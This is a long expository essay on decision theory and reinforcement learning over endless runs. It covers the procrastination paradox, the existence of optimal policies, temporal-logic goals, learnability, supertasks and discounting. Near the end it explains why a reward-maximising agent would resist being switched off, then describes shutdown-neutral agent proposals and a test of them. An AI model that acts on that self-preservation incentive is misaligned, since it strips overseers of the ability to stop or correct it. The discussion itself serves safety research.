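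The paradox comes from research on how an agent could trust its future self or the successors it builds. *Vingean Reflection* explains that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such trust. The theorem implies that a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An agent that trusted its own proofs about every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. A design called Marcello's Waterfall avoids this by having each agent trust the next one's slightly different system. But because an agent with this design trusts its future self to achieve the goal, it is willing to put the goal off forever. At least two other designs, Model Polymorphism and the Consistency Waterfall, avoid both problems.

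The AI researcher Jessica Taylor constructed a version that uses probabilities instead of proofs. It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program consults the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below the threshold, but if the two are equal, it may give either answer, at random if necessary. This leeway prevents contradictions. For example, if a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then does the opposite, the oracle can answer at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

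Let aᵢ be the probability that agent i presses the button, and bᵢ the oracle's probability that agent i or a later agent presses it. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may do anything if bᵢ₊₁ is 1. The program for bᵢ outputs 1 if agent i presses or if the program for bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1. It can't run the programs for infinitely many later agents, so it uses the oracle to generate a random output for the program for bᵢ₊₁, which is 1 with probability bᵢ₊₁.

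Suppose some bᵢ were below 1. Then bᵢ₊₁ would be below 1 too, since any press by a later agent counts towards both. But then agent i would have to press, making bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ is 1. This doesn't restrict the aᵢ, which can all be 0. The oracle can then consistently be certain that some agent will press the button and also certain, of each agent, that it won't.

The reasoning lacks a base case. If there were only 100 agents, agent 100 would have no successor and would have to press the button, so the earlier agents would be right to rely on it. In an endless series, b₁ gets its value from b₂, b₂ from b₃, and so on, without any of them depending on an actual press. If nobody presses, each bᵢ only has to equal the next one. Setting them all to 0 would satisfy this and be true, but the agents' rule excludes it, which leaves only the false answer, 1. In a comment on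 *Vingean Reflection*, a reader argues that a solution must ensure that some particular version of the agent has done the necessary work instead of leaving it to another version.

With a discount factor γ < 1, pressing now is worth 1 and leaving it to a successor is worth at most γ. Every agent therefore presses, however much it trusts the next one.

### When a best plan must exist

In all these examples, what an agent does arbitrarily late can make a large difference to its utility. We can rule this out by requiring that, for any tolerance, there is a number N such that any two runs that agree for the first N steps differ in utility by less than the tolerance. Mathematicians call such a utility function continuous. If it is continuous and there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, the agent has a best policy.

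To prove this, let V be the smallest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds, and take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach V. We only need to consider policies that don't randomise.

1. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of the policies share the same one. Keep those and discard the rest.
2. There are finitely many histories of one cycle and finitely many ways to respond to them, so infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree on the second step. Keep those.
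3. Continuing in this way defines a policy that, for any N, agrees for N steps with infinitely many policies in the sequence.
4. Policies that agree for N steps produce the same first N steps with the same probabilities, so for large N their expected utilities are almost equal. The new policy's expected utility is therefore as close to V as we like, so it equals V.

The lazy agent satisfies every step except the last. Its policies wait longer and longer before acting, so they match the policy of never acting for more and more of the time. But their utilities approach 1, while the utility of never acting is 0.

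*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives a shorter version of the proof. If two policies first differ at step T, the distance between them is e⁻ᵀ. With this distance the set of policies is compact, meaning every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. Any continuous function of the policy therefore has a maximum.

Discounted rewards qualify if they are bounded, since late rewards then add almost nothing to the total. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which also uses reflective oracles, agents maximise discounted rewards, and each has an optimal policy in every environment. Under these conditions, if the best plans for longer and longer horizons converge, their limit is a best endless plan. Hutter's limit set is then also safe to use, because it contains only best actions.

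The proof needs finitely many actions because otherwise even a single step may have no best choice. Meacham's example is an agent that can name any whole number and receive that many dollars.

Bounded rewards also matter to whether an optimal policy exists, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. Dividing the lazy agent's reward at step k by γᵏ⁻¹ cancels the discounting, so the agent again has no best plan.

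Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a series of bets with unbounded stakes, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. Bet 1 pays $3 if tails comes up on the first toss and costs $1 if it never comes up. Bet 2 costs $4 if tails comes up on the first toss and pays $9 if it comes up on the second. Bet 3 costs $10 if tails comes up on the second toss and pays $21 if it comes up on the third, and so on. The first n bets together have an expected gain of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, which approaches $2 as n grows. But anyone who takes all the bets loses exactly $1. If tails comes up, they win one bet but lose a dollar more than that on the next, and if it never does, they lose $1 on Bet 1.

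Continuity is a stronger condition than we need to prove that a best plan exists, because the proof still works if the limit plan is suddenly better than the plans that approach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case from Earman and Norton, in which each member of a pyramid scheme goes $1,000 into debt and then makes a profit by selling to two new members. At every finite stage the newest members are in debt, but after infinitely many stages everyone has made a profit.

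### What continuity rules out

Taylor was not sure that we should want utility to be continuous. If it is, a civilisation that flourishes for some long but finite time and then dies out must be almost as good as one that lasts forever. With discounting, we can calculate that time. If the effective horizon is a million steps, a civilisation that flourishes for 4.6 million steps and then ends has 99% of the value of one that never ends. Many people would deny that any finite number of steps could be almost as good as lasting forever.

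Arntzenius and colleagues raise a related objection to bounded utilities. They imagine that Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. These preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility. With finitely many actions and observations, a continuous utility function is always bounded, so it can't represent these preferences.

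These objections are about what is worth wanting, and the existence of a best plan doesn't answer them. Someone who rejects continuity can still ask an agent for a plan that is good enough. Meacham suggests that if no option is best, an agent may choose any option whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the least upper bound, or above some very large number if there is no upper bound. The lazy agent could then act at step 1,000 and earn 0.999. This works if the agent chooses a whole plan and sticks to it, but an agent that reconsiders at every step would still have a reason to wait.

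### Binding oneself in advance

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve's problem is that she can't bind herself (commit irrevocably to a course of action), not that she is irrational. If she could bind herself to taking the first million pieces and no more, she would stay in Eden and eat nearly all of the apple. Designers can bind an agent in this way by fixing its entire policy in advance.

The binding has to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out to them that if Eve had an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she would take infinitely many with probability 1. The same kind of unreliability would solve the procrastination paradox, because if each agent had that chance of pressing the button by accident, somebody would press it with probability 1, after about ten million steps on average.

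Meacham examines a principle behind this defence, which is that bad results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. If binding just means having the willpower to carry out a plan, it doesn't help Eve, because someone who follows standard decision theory at every choice still takes every piece. So binding must give her additional options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of a whole course of action.

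Without those options, causal decision theory, which judges choices by what they cause, recommends against following its own rule. Before Satan makes his first offer, it rates a rule of taking only the first 100 pieces more highly. According to the principle, this is not a flaw in the theory, but the principle also affects other debates.

In Newcomb's problem, a nearly perfect predictor puts a million dollars in a box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A second box always contains a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, so it recommends taking only the first box, and agents who do this usually end up richer.

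Defenders of causal decision theory reply that evidential decision theory also makes agents poorer in some cases, for example if both boxes are transparent. Under the binding principle, those cases no longer count against evidential decision theory, because an agent who could commit in advance to taking one box would do well in them. But Newcomb's problem still counts against causal decision theory if the prediction was made before the agent was born, since no commitment can change it. The principle therefore strengthens an argument against causal decision theory, the theory Arntzenius and colleagues accept.

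Meacham rejects the principle, comparing it to an earlier one about mixed acts, in which an agent leaves its choice to chance. Binding is still just as useful to an agent capable of it, but Meacham's objection makes it harder to excuse a theory that leads other agents to disaster.

### Whether infinite problems need an answer

Some people doubt that a decision theory has to give sensible answers to infinite problems, because many ways of reasoning fail on them and nobody in a finite universe will face one. Arntzenius and colleagues consider excluding such problems by banning infinitely many options and unbounded utilities, but they call this a "craven line of retreat" and would accept it only as a last resort. They think the bans are ad hoc and don't address what the puzzles have in common. The procrastination paradox provides a more direct reply to the doubt. People can see at once that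 somebody has to press the button, so a formal theory of reasoning that doesn't capture this leaves out something they understand.

Hutter's lazy agent is also a reason to take these problems seriously, because its mistake doesn't require an infinite run. If the agent always looks two steps ahead and somebody switches it off without warning after 1,000 steps, it earns nothing, although acting at any step after the first would have earned it at least 1/2.

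## Goals about what happens eventually

One of the simplest goals for an endless run is to act eventually, which Hutter's lazy agent fails to do. Every run either fulfils such a goal or doesn't, so success is well defined even if the run's states never settle and there is no moment after all its steps.

### Infinitely often and eventually always

Engineers often state such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing endless sequences. "Eventually" means at the current step or some later one, and "always" means at the current step and every later one. The two can be combined. A lamp that is "always eventually on" is on infinitely often, because after any step there is a later one at which it is on. "Eventually always on" means that from some step onward, the lamp stays on.

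The toggling agent's lamp is on infinitely often and off infinitely often, so it is neither eventually always on nor eventually always off. We can determine all of this without defining a limit state for the lamp.

With a reward of 1 for On and 0 for Off, the lamp is on infinitely often exactly when the upper limit of the rewards is 1, and it stays on from some point onward exactly when the lower limit is 1. Mayr and Munday note that this correspondence can fail if there are infinitely many possible rewards. For example, the rewards −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, … have an upper limit of 0, but all of them are negative.

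The long-run average is a poor guide to either goal. A lamp that is on only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … is on infinitely often, but its average is 0. A lamp that follows Hutter's doubling blocks is also on infinitely often, but it has no long-run average.

"Infinitely often" also puts no limit on the wait between one time and the next. Suppose an agent takes one step per second and turns the lamp on only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The tenth time comes after about 32 years and the eleventh after about 317, yet the agent still fulfils the goal.

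### What a finite record can settle

Anyone watching a system has only a finite record of its run. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) study a version of temporal logic that assigns one of three verdicts to a goal, given such a record. The goal is true if every endless continuation of the record fulfils it, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. Before the first step, "the lamp is on at some step" and "the lamp is off at some step" are both unknown, although every endless run fulfils at least one of them.

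| Goal | Does the toggling agent fulfil it? | Can a finite record prove it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On within the first 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On at some step | Yes | Yes | No |
| On at every step | No | No | Yes |
| On infinitely often | Yes | No | No |
| Eventually always on | No | No | No |

For the last two goals, the verdict stays unknown forever. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a record "ugly" if no extension of it allows a verdict, and for these goals every record is ugly, including the empty one.

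Both are tail objectives, meaning that changing finitely many steps of a run never affects whether the run fulfils them. "A long-run average of at least 1/2" is another, since no finite stretch affects a long-run average. If some runs fulfil a tail objective and others don't, no finite record can show whether a run fulfils it. Take one run of each kind and replace the first n steps of both with any record of n steps. Both runs now begin with the same record, but one still fulfils the objective and the other still doesn't, because only n steps have changed.

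*From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* (2021) has a stricter definition, which also requires that adding or removing steps at the start makes no difference. "On infinitely often" still meets it, but "on at infinitely many even-numbered steps" doesn't, because a toggling agent that starts in Off fulfils that goal but fails it if we delete the first step.

We can still be certain that the toggling agent turns its lamp on infinitely often, because we know its rule. The proof about records assumes that anything could happen next. If we know what the agent will do, or that the bulb has broken and nobody can replace it, we may be able to reach a verdict that the record alone doesn't support.

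### Learning from a fixed number of samples

An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to work from a finite record. Researchers call an objective PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the probabilities of moving between states, because the learner doesn't know them.

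Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *Reinforcement Learning for General LTL Objectives Is Intractable* (2021) that a temporal-logic goal is PAC-learnable only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide it. Of the goals in the table, only "on within the first 100 steps" meets this condition.

A machine with two buttons shows the difficulty. Its lamp is initially off. Each press of the good button turns the lamp on with probability p, and each press of the bad button permanently breaks it with probability p, but most presses do nothing. The learner doesn't know which button is which, but it can reset the machine and try again as often as it likes. The goal is for the lamp to come on eventually. Always pressing the good button achieves this with probability 1, and always pressing the bad one never does.

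The chance that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the learner has no evidence about the buttons. Any press that would light the lamp under one arrangement would break it under the other, so a policy's chances of success under the two arrangements add up to at most 1. No policy can be nearly optimal in both. In at least one of them, the learner therefore ends up with a bad policy with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this down to δ, it needs at least

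log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 presses if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The number grows without bound as p approaches 0, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, that no PAC algorithm exists for goals of reaching a state or avoiding one forever.

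Discounting removes the difficulty by giving slow results little weight. Suppose the agent instead earns a single reward of 1 when the lamp comes on, with a discount factor of 0.99. If p is one in a million, the lamp takes so long to light that even the good button has an expected total of only about 0.0001. The agent loses at most that much by choosing the wrong button, so it doesn't need to find out which button is good.

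### Objectives that an agent can learn

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, extended this reasoning to every continuous objective. Continuity, which guaranteed a best plan in the previous section, means that events after a long enough horizon H can change the score only slightly.

The proof cuts each run off after H steps and scores it as if it then continued in some fixed way, such as repeating one state and action forever. This barely changes any score. Treating each possible history as a separate state then gives a finite-horizon problem, for which PAC algorithms already exist. With 10 combinations of state and action and a horizon of 66 steps, there are 10⁶⁶ full-length histories, so the theorem shows only that learning is possible in principle. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition.

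This first theorem assumes that the learner can look up the exact score of any endless run, which no computer can do. A second theorem requires the objective to be computable, meaning that a program can read the run one step at a time and print approximations to its score, with the nth within 2⁻ⁿ. Such an objective is continuous, because the program has read only finitely many steps when it prints each approximation. The learner can also compute the horizon it needs. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, 66 steps determine the discounted total to within 0.01.

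A yes-or-no goal scores either 1 or 0, so it is continuous only if it is always decided within a fixed number of steps. For temporal-logic goals, the 2023 paper's condition for learnability is therefore the same as the earlier paper's. For objectives in general, continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues constructed a discontinuous objective that is PAC-learnable, but they knew of no earlier example.

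### Learning without a deadline

The negative results rule out a guarantee of learning by a fixed deadline, but an agent can still learn eventually. PAC learning of a goal such as "reach the target" becomes possible if the learner knows the smallest nonzero probability of moving between states. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) guesses this probability. At stage k it assumes that the probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and collects enough samples that, if the assumption is right, the tolerance and the failure probability are both 1/2ᵏ.

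For the machine with two buttons, suppose p is 1/1,000. The assumption is then correct from stage 10 onward, and the chance of choosing a bad policy at any of those stages is at most

1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/512

Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every policy from some stage onward is exactly optimal. But that stage depends on the environment's unknown probabilities, so the learner can't tell whether it has reached it.

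### Turning goals into average reward

Most learning algorithms need numerical rewards, so researchers have looked for ways to translate temporal-logic goals into them. Discounted rewards can't express these goals in general, because an agent that takes longer to reach a target earns less even if it is just as certain to get there. Long-run average reward seems a better match but has the opposite weakness.

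Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward for each move depends only on that move, a single visit doesn't change the average over an endless run, so a car that never visits the station can earn the same average as one that visits it once, and no choice of such rewards can express the goal.

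They solve this with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the relevant history and sets the rewards accordingly. Here it records whether the car has visited the station never, once or more than once, and gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the record is "once". Only a car that visits exactly once has an average reward of 1. Le and colleagues prove that a suitable reward machine exists for every temporal-logic goal in a problem with finitely many states and actions, even if the designer doesn't know the probabilities. In the general construction, the machine also has to record which moves the agent has already tried, so it can be exponentially large.

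*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent can learn in a single run, without resets of its environment. It considers goals that stay fulfilled no matter what finite series of steps we add at the start, such as "eventually always on", and assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The paper's reward machine gives a reward of 1 whenever its automaton registers progress towards the goal. The agent can restart the automaton after a false start, but receives a penalty for doing so. If the penalty is large enough, a standard learning algorithm converges to a policy with the highest possible chance of fulfilling the goal.

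The guarantee covers policies that depend only on the current states of the environment and the automaton. An agent with unlimited memory could keep the lamp on for one step before a restart, then for two steps, then three, and so on. This agent fails the goal, but its restarts become so rare that its average matches that of an agent that leaves the lamp on forever.

Kazemi and colleagues also combine a temporal goal with an ordinary reward. In one example, an agent earns 1 per step in one place but must visit another infinitely often, and each visit takes two steps that earn nothing. If it collects k rewards between visits, its average reward per step is k/(k + 2), or 0.99 for k = 198. If k keeps growing, the average tends to 1 and the agent still visits infinitely often, so it fully meets both objectives. But the visits become ever rarer, which would be a problem if they were meant for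 maintenance or inspection. Requiring at least one visit in every 200 steps would prevent this, and a finite record could show a violation.

### An answer that is the last guess

A goal can also refer to whatever a process settles on. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam separately studied computation in the limit, in which a computer prints a series of guesses. If the guesses stop changing, the guess it settles on counts as its answer.

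The method can solve the halting problem. The computer guesses that a program will never stop, runs it, and changes the guess if the program stops. It changes its guess at most once and always ends up with the right answer. The infinite-time machine of Hamkins and Lewis runs through the same guesses, but it can read off the final one at stage ω. An ordinary computer never reaches a stage at which a guess of "never" is confirmed. There is also no general method for determining when a guess is final, because we could use it to solve the halting problem in finite time.

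Some questions are too hard even for this kind of computation. Suppose an observer watches a lamp and guesses after each step whether it will be on infinitely often. An opponent can turn the lamp on for one step after each "no" and keep it off otherwise. If the observer guesses "no" infinitely often, the lamp is on infinitely often, so the guesses never settle on the right answer. If the observer eventually stops guessing "no", the lamp eventually stays off, and the observer's remaining guesses, all "yes", are wrong. By contrast, an observer who wants to know whether the lamp will ever be on can guess "no" until it comes on and "yes" from then on.

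### Logical induction

Sometimes we can prove that a process settles without being able to say when. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them every day. We can treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must not let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

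This condition forces every price to converge. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy one bet at the low price and sell it at the high price. The trader would never risk more than $0.40 in a single bet but would gain at least $0.20 each time, so the total profit would grow without limit. The price of a provable statement converges to $1 and that of a refutable one to $0.

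No program can compute, for every statement, a day from which its price stays within $0.25 of its limit. With such a program, we could check the price on that day and always answer in finite time, saying "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic.

### What people would want after reflection

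In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Taken to its limit, this proposal makes the AI's goal whatever values people would settle on after unlimited reflection.

Nobody has proved that human values would settle. Prices in logical induction converge because a trader could exploit them if they didn't, but we know of no similar pressure that would stop a person from changing their mind endlessly.

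*On the limits of idealized values* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses this problem for the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. Even the order in which someone hears the arguments might matter. Where reflection ends could then depend on the path it takes, as with the robot and the two stairwells. We could pick one procedure and call its result correct, but our reasons for picking it would have to come from the values we already have.

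Yudkowsky's proposal is a partial reply, because under it the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Different procedures might all lead to the conclusion that torture is wrong, for example, but give different answers about how to weigh art against comfort. The reply covers only the questions on which the procedures agree, and someone still has to decide which procedures to include.

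Another reply, to which Carlsmith is sympathetic, treats our imagined wiser selves as advisers rather than as the authority that makes our values correct. Their advice can be useful even if they disagree, but we may eventually have to decide for ourselves what to care about. On this view, reflection does not need to have a limit, but we have to give up the idea that the right answer is already fixed.

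Even if reflection converges, an AI that follows Yudkowsky's proposal has to act on its latest estimate of the result without knowing whether that estimate is final. Putnam's computer can replace a wrong guess without consequence, but the AI may already have done something irreversible based on a wrong estimate.

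## Where the comparison with physical supertasks fails

The main difference between Thomson's lamp and an endless agent is that the lamp's process is finished two minutes after the start, while the agent's is never finished. An AI that acts on its latest estimate of what people would want therefore can't wait for an endless process of reflection to finish.

In both cases, a complete account of the finite stages leaves a question open, and answering it requires an additional premise. The presses before the two-minute mark don't determine the lamp's state at the mark, and the rewards at each step don't determine the value of the whole run. Someone who knows every reward that the agent with doubling blocks will ever receive still can't tell whether its run is better than a steady 1/2 until they choose a rule for scoring it.

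### An agent has no two-minute mark

If each of an agent's steps takes at least δ seconds, the agent has taken at most t/δ steps after t seconds. For example, an agent whose steps each take at least one second has taken at most 3.2 × 10¹⁶ steps after a billion years. Its history is therefore finite at every time. Since an agent that runs without end has no time after all its steps, it has no state at such a time.

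Thomson's lamp can be switched infinitely many times in two minutes only because the presses speed up without limit. If each press moves the button one millimetre, the 46th has to fit into 60/2⁴⁵ seconds. Light travels about half a millimetre in that time, so from then on the button would have to move faster than light. Earman and Norton's bouncing ball doesn't have this problem, because its bounces get smaller as they get quicker. An agent that does the same amount of work at every step can't avoid the problem in this way.

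### A missing fact and a missing convention

If someone built Thomson's lamp, it would be either on or off at the two-minute mark. The description of the lamp leaves out this physical fact, but two people who disagreed about it could find out who was wrong by looking. Now suppose one designer scores the agent with doubling blocks at 1/3, its lower limit, and another scores it at 2/3, its upper limit. They can agree about everything that happens in the run, and no observation would show that either is mistaken, because the objective doesn't assign the run a score until someone chooses a convention.

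The lamp's state at the mark comes after all the presses and can't change any of them. For an agent, the convention also affects the finite stages, because the agent chooses even its first action by a rule for scoring the whole run. An agent scored by the upper limit may leave its lamp off for longer and longer periods, and one scored by the long-run average may waste its first million steps. So although such conventions aren't true or false, a designer can easily choose one that leads to bad behaviour.

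Some limit states also depend on a convention, as in Hamkins and Lewis's infinite-time Turing machine. But Hamkins and Lewis only needed their convention to produce an interesting theory, whereas a designer has to accept the consequences of what the agent does.

### Machines that speed up

Perhaps a physical machine could complete an endless computation, so that there is a moment after all its steps. Potgieter (2008), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, traces the idea to Hermann Weyl, who in 1927 considered a device that performs infinitely many steps in a finite time. A Zeno machine is a Turing machine that takes half an hour over its first step, a quarter of an hour over its second, and so on, so that all its steps fit into one hour. *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* notes that such a machine may run without end on its internal timescale, which counts steps, but always finishes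 by a fixed time on the external one.

Potgieter describes two programs for the machine. The first addresses the halting problem much as Hamkins and Lewis's machine does, by writing 0 in an output cell and changing it to 1 if the simulated program stops. The cell changes at most once, so its value after an hour is the natural answer.

The second program looks for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It writes 0 in the output cell, searches a block of 100 numbers, writes 1 if it finds a pair, and repeats this with the next block. If there are only finitely many pairs, the cell eventually stays at 0. If there are infinitely many, the cell switches between 0 and 1 forever, and its final content is undefined.

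If we follow Benacerraf and accept that either content is consistent with endless switching, then, as Potgieter points out, a 0 after an hour would no longer show that the pairs run out, because it might also appear after infinitely many 1s. To make the machine useful, we have to specify what an unsettled cell means. Potgieter counts the machine as giving an answer only if the cell settles, so that "Thomson's Lamp may not start an output string". Under Hamkins and Lewis's upper-limit rule, the cell would contain 1 exactly when there are infinitely many pairs.

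*Hypercomputation* (2012) reports a related objection from the philosopher Oron Shagrir. An accelerating machine has no state to mark the end of an endless computation, whereas the infinite-time Turing machine has one by definition. So acceleration provides a time after all the steps, but we still need a rule for the machine's state at that time.

### An observer who comes after every step

*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) lists Zeno machines among the proposed designs for "hypercomputing", or computing what no Turing machine can. Another design relies on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, instead of a machine that speeds up. In this theory, the time that passes between two events depends on the route a traveller takes between them.

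The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who meet and then part. Bob's journey lasts forever by his own clock. Alice travels for a finite time by hers and reaches an event that can receive signals from every point of Bob's journey. A spacetime that allows this is called a Malament–Hogarth spacetime.

Bob could use his endless time to test Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He checks 4, 6, 8 and so on at a steady pace and sends Alice a signal if he finds an exception. If she reaches the event without receiving a signal, she knows there are no exceptions.

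Alice could therefore answer questions that no one could answer from a finite record, such as whether a lamp stays off forever. Bob could watch the lamp and signal if it came on. If Alice received no signal, she would know the lamp had never come on.

But this doesn't give the toggling agent a final state. Suppose Bob carries the agent's lamp. His journey has no last moment, so his lamp has no state after all its switches, even though Alice reaches an event with all the switches in her past. Bob's lamp isn't present at that event, unlike Thomson's lamp, which still exists at the two-minute mark.

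Bob could instead send a signal at every switch, and each signal could flip a second lamp that Alice carries, making it a version of Thomson's lamp. It would have to be on or off when she reached the event, but Bob's signals wouldn't determine which. Potgieter notes that computations in these spacetimes have the same problem with the final state. Proponents can avoid it by imagining that a black hole destroys the machine or the observer at the right moment, though Potgieter questions whether that counts as a step in a computation.

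### Objections from physics

It isn't clear that our universe allows even Alice's limited advantage. In anti-de Sitter spacetime, the simplest example of a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, Bob would need an infinite amount of fuel to complete his route, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Blueshift would also increase the frequency of his signals without limit on their way to Alice, and it would amplify even the slightest thermal noise in the same way. If he found an exception to Goldbach's conjecture late in his search, she might be unable to distinguish his signal from the noise.

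Other spacetimes avoid both problems but have different ones. In some, a traveller can return to their own past. Others have "holes" that may not be physically reasonable. Every Malament–Hogarth spacetime also contains a naked singularity, where determinism breaks down. In 1979 Roger Penrose conjectured that no physically reasonable spacetime contains one. The encyclopedia treats the question as open.

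A rotating black hole is a more realistic candidate. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) describes the arrangement. The computer runs forever while the programmer dives past the black hole's horizon, from which nothing can return, so the programmer could never bring the answer back out. An old objection was that tidal forces would tear the programmer apart. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), this is true of a black hole without rotation or charge, but the forces are negligible in a slowly rotating one.

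The blueshift is harder to avoid. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* describes these spacetimes as gravitational amplifiers with no upper limit. It also says physicists came to suppose that nobody could cross a rotating black hole, although later work on related black holes cast doubt on this. *Closed Timelike Curves in Relativistic Computation* (2011) adds that black holes slowly evaporate and that an endless computation may need unlimited space, two further difficulties that proponents have tried to address.

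The need for space matters because endless time does not help a computer with limited memory. If a computer with m bits of memory is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Its programmer could therefore learn the answer after a finite time, without a black hole. Alice and Bob's arrangement helps only with computations that can keep using more memory.

Most recently, *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) argues that quantum effects block attempts to use Malament–Hogarth spacetimes and limit how much computing time an observer can gain. If so, Alice could receive the result of a very long computation in a short time, but she could never reach a time after an endless one.

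### Agents that stop at random

The usual mathematics still applies to real agents, even though they stop. Boutilier and colleagues note that discounting suits a process that may end at any step with probability 1 − γ, such as a robot that can break down. They call this a "finite but uncertain horizon".

On this reading, the agent reaches step n with probability γⁿ⁻¹ and runs forever with probability 0. Its expected total reward therefore equals the discounted total, even though late rewards count as much as early ones. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average, and the chance that it lasts more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

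The last step is step n with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹. The normalised discounted value gives step n the same weight, so it equals the expected reward on the last step. If the toggling agent starts in On, the probability that its lamp is on when it stops is 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2 as the chance of stopping at each step falls towards 0. So 1/2, the number Thomson dismissed, is roughly the chance that the lamp is on if the agent stops at a random time far in the future.

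Designers rarely choose γ by estimating when a machine will break down. If γ were the probability of surviving each step, an agent that takes one step per second with a γ of 0.99 would have an expected life of 100 seconds. An expected life of a year would require a γ of about 0.99999997. That is close to the limit as γ approaches 1, where a small difference in average reward can justify a very long delay.

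The reading also depends on the agent being unable to influence when it stops. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of stopping after each one, so its expected total is 100. Halving that chance would raise the expected total to 200, so the agent would give up almost 100 in reward to do it. An agent that maximises its total reward and can affect its lifetime therefore has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

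### Definitions for a finite universe

Another response is to remove infinity from the definitions. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that infinite sets cause needless mathematical difficulties for AI. He cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. This bound grows with the square of the universe's age. In a trillion years the universe will be about 74 times as old, and the bound about 5,500 times as large. If a designer assumes a limit of 10¹²⁴ bits, that limit will still exceed the bound.

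Hibbard's agents model their environment with programs that can make random choices but have a fixed amount of memory. An agent looks for the program that best explains its history, giving a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This search is finite because the agent only needs to check programs up to the length of one that lists everything it has observed. That program predicts the history with certainty, and any longer program has a smaller weight and can't predict the history better.

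This makes the agent's model computable in principle, though the search takes far too long to be practical. But an agent with limited memory can still run forever. The toggling agent, for example, needs only two states to keep switching. Finite memory does rule out blocks that keep doubling forever, but the doubling can continue for a very long time. A 100-bit counter can time a block of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would last about 4 × 10²² years at one step per second.

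Hibbard also uses limits to assess whether the method will lead an agent to identify the true program, by examining the probability of error as the history grows without bound. This is consistent with finite definitions because every history is still finite. Limits therefore remain useful to someone who rejects infinite runs, since they describe what happens in long runs of unspecified length.

### Comparing only runs of equal length

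The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. The aim is to remove their reason to resist being switched off. An agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one won't give anything up to make its run longer.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game longer, and measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to end up with each available game length. Usefulness compares the number of coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

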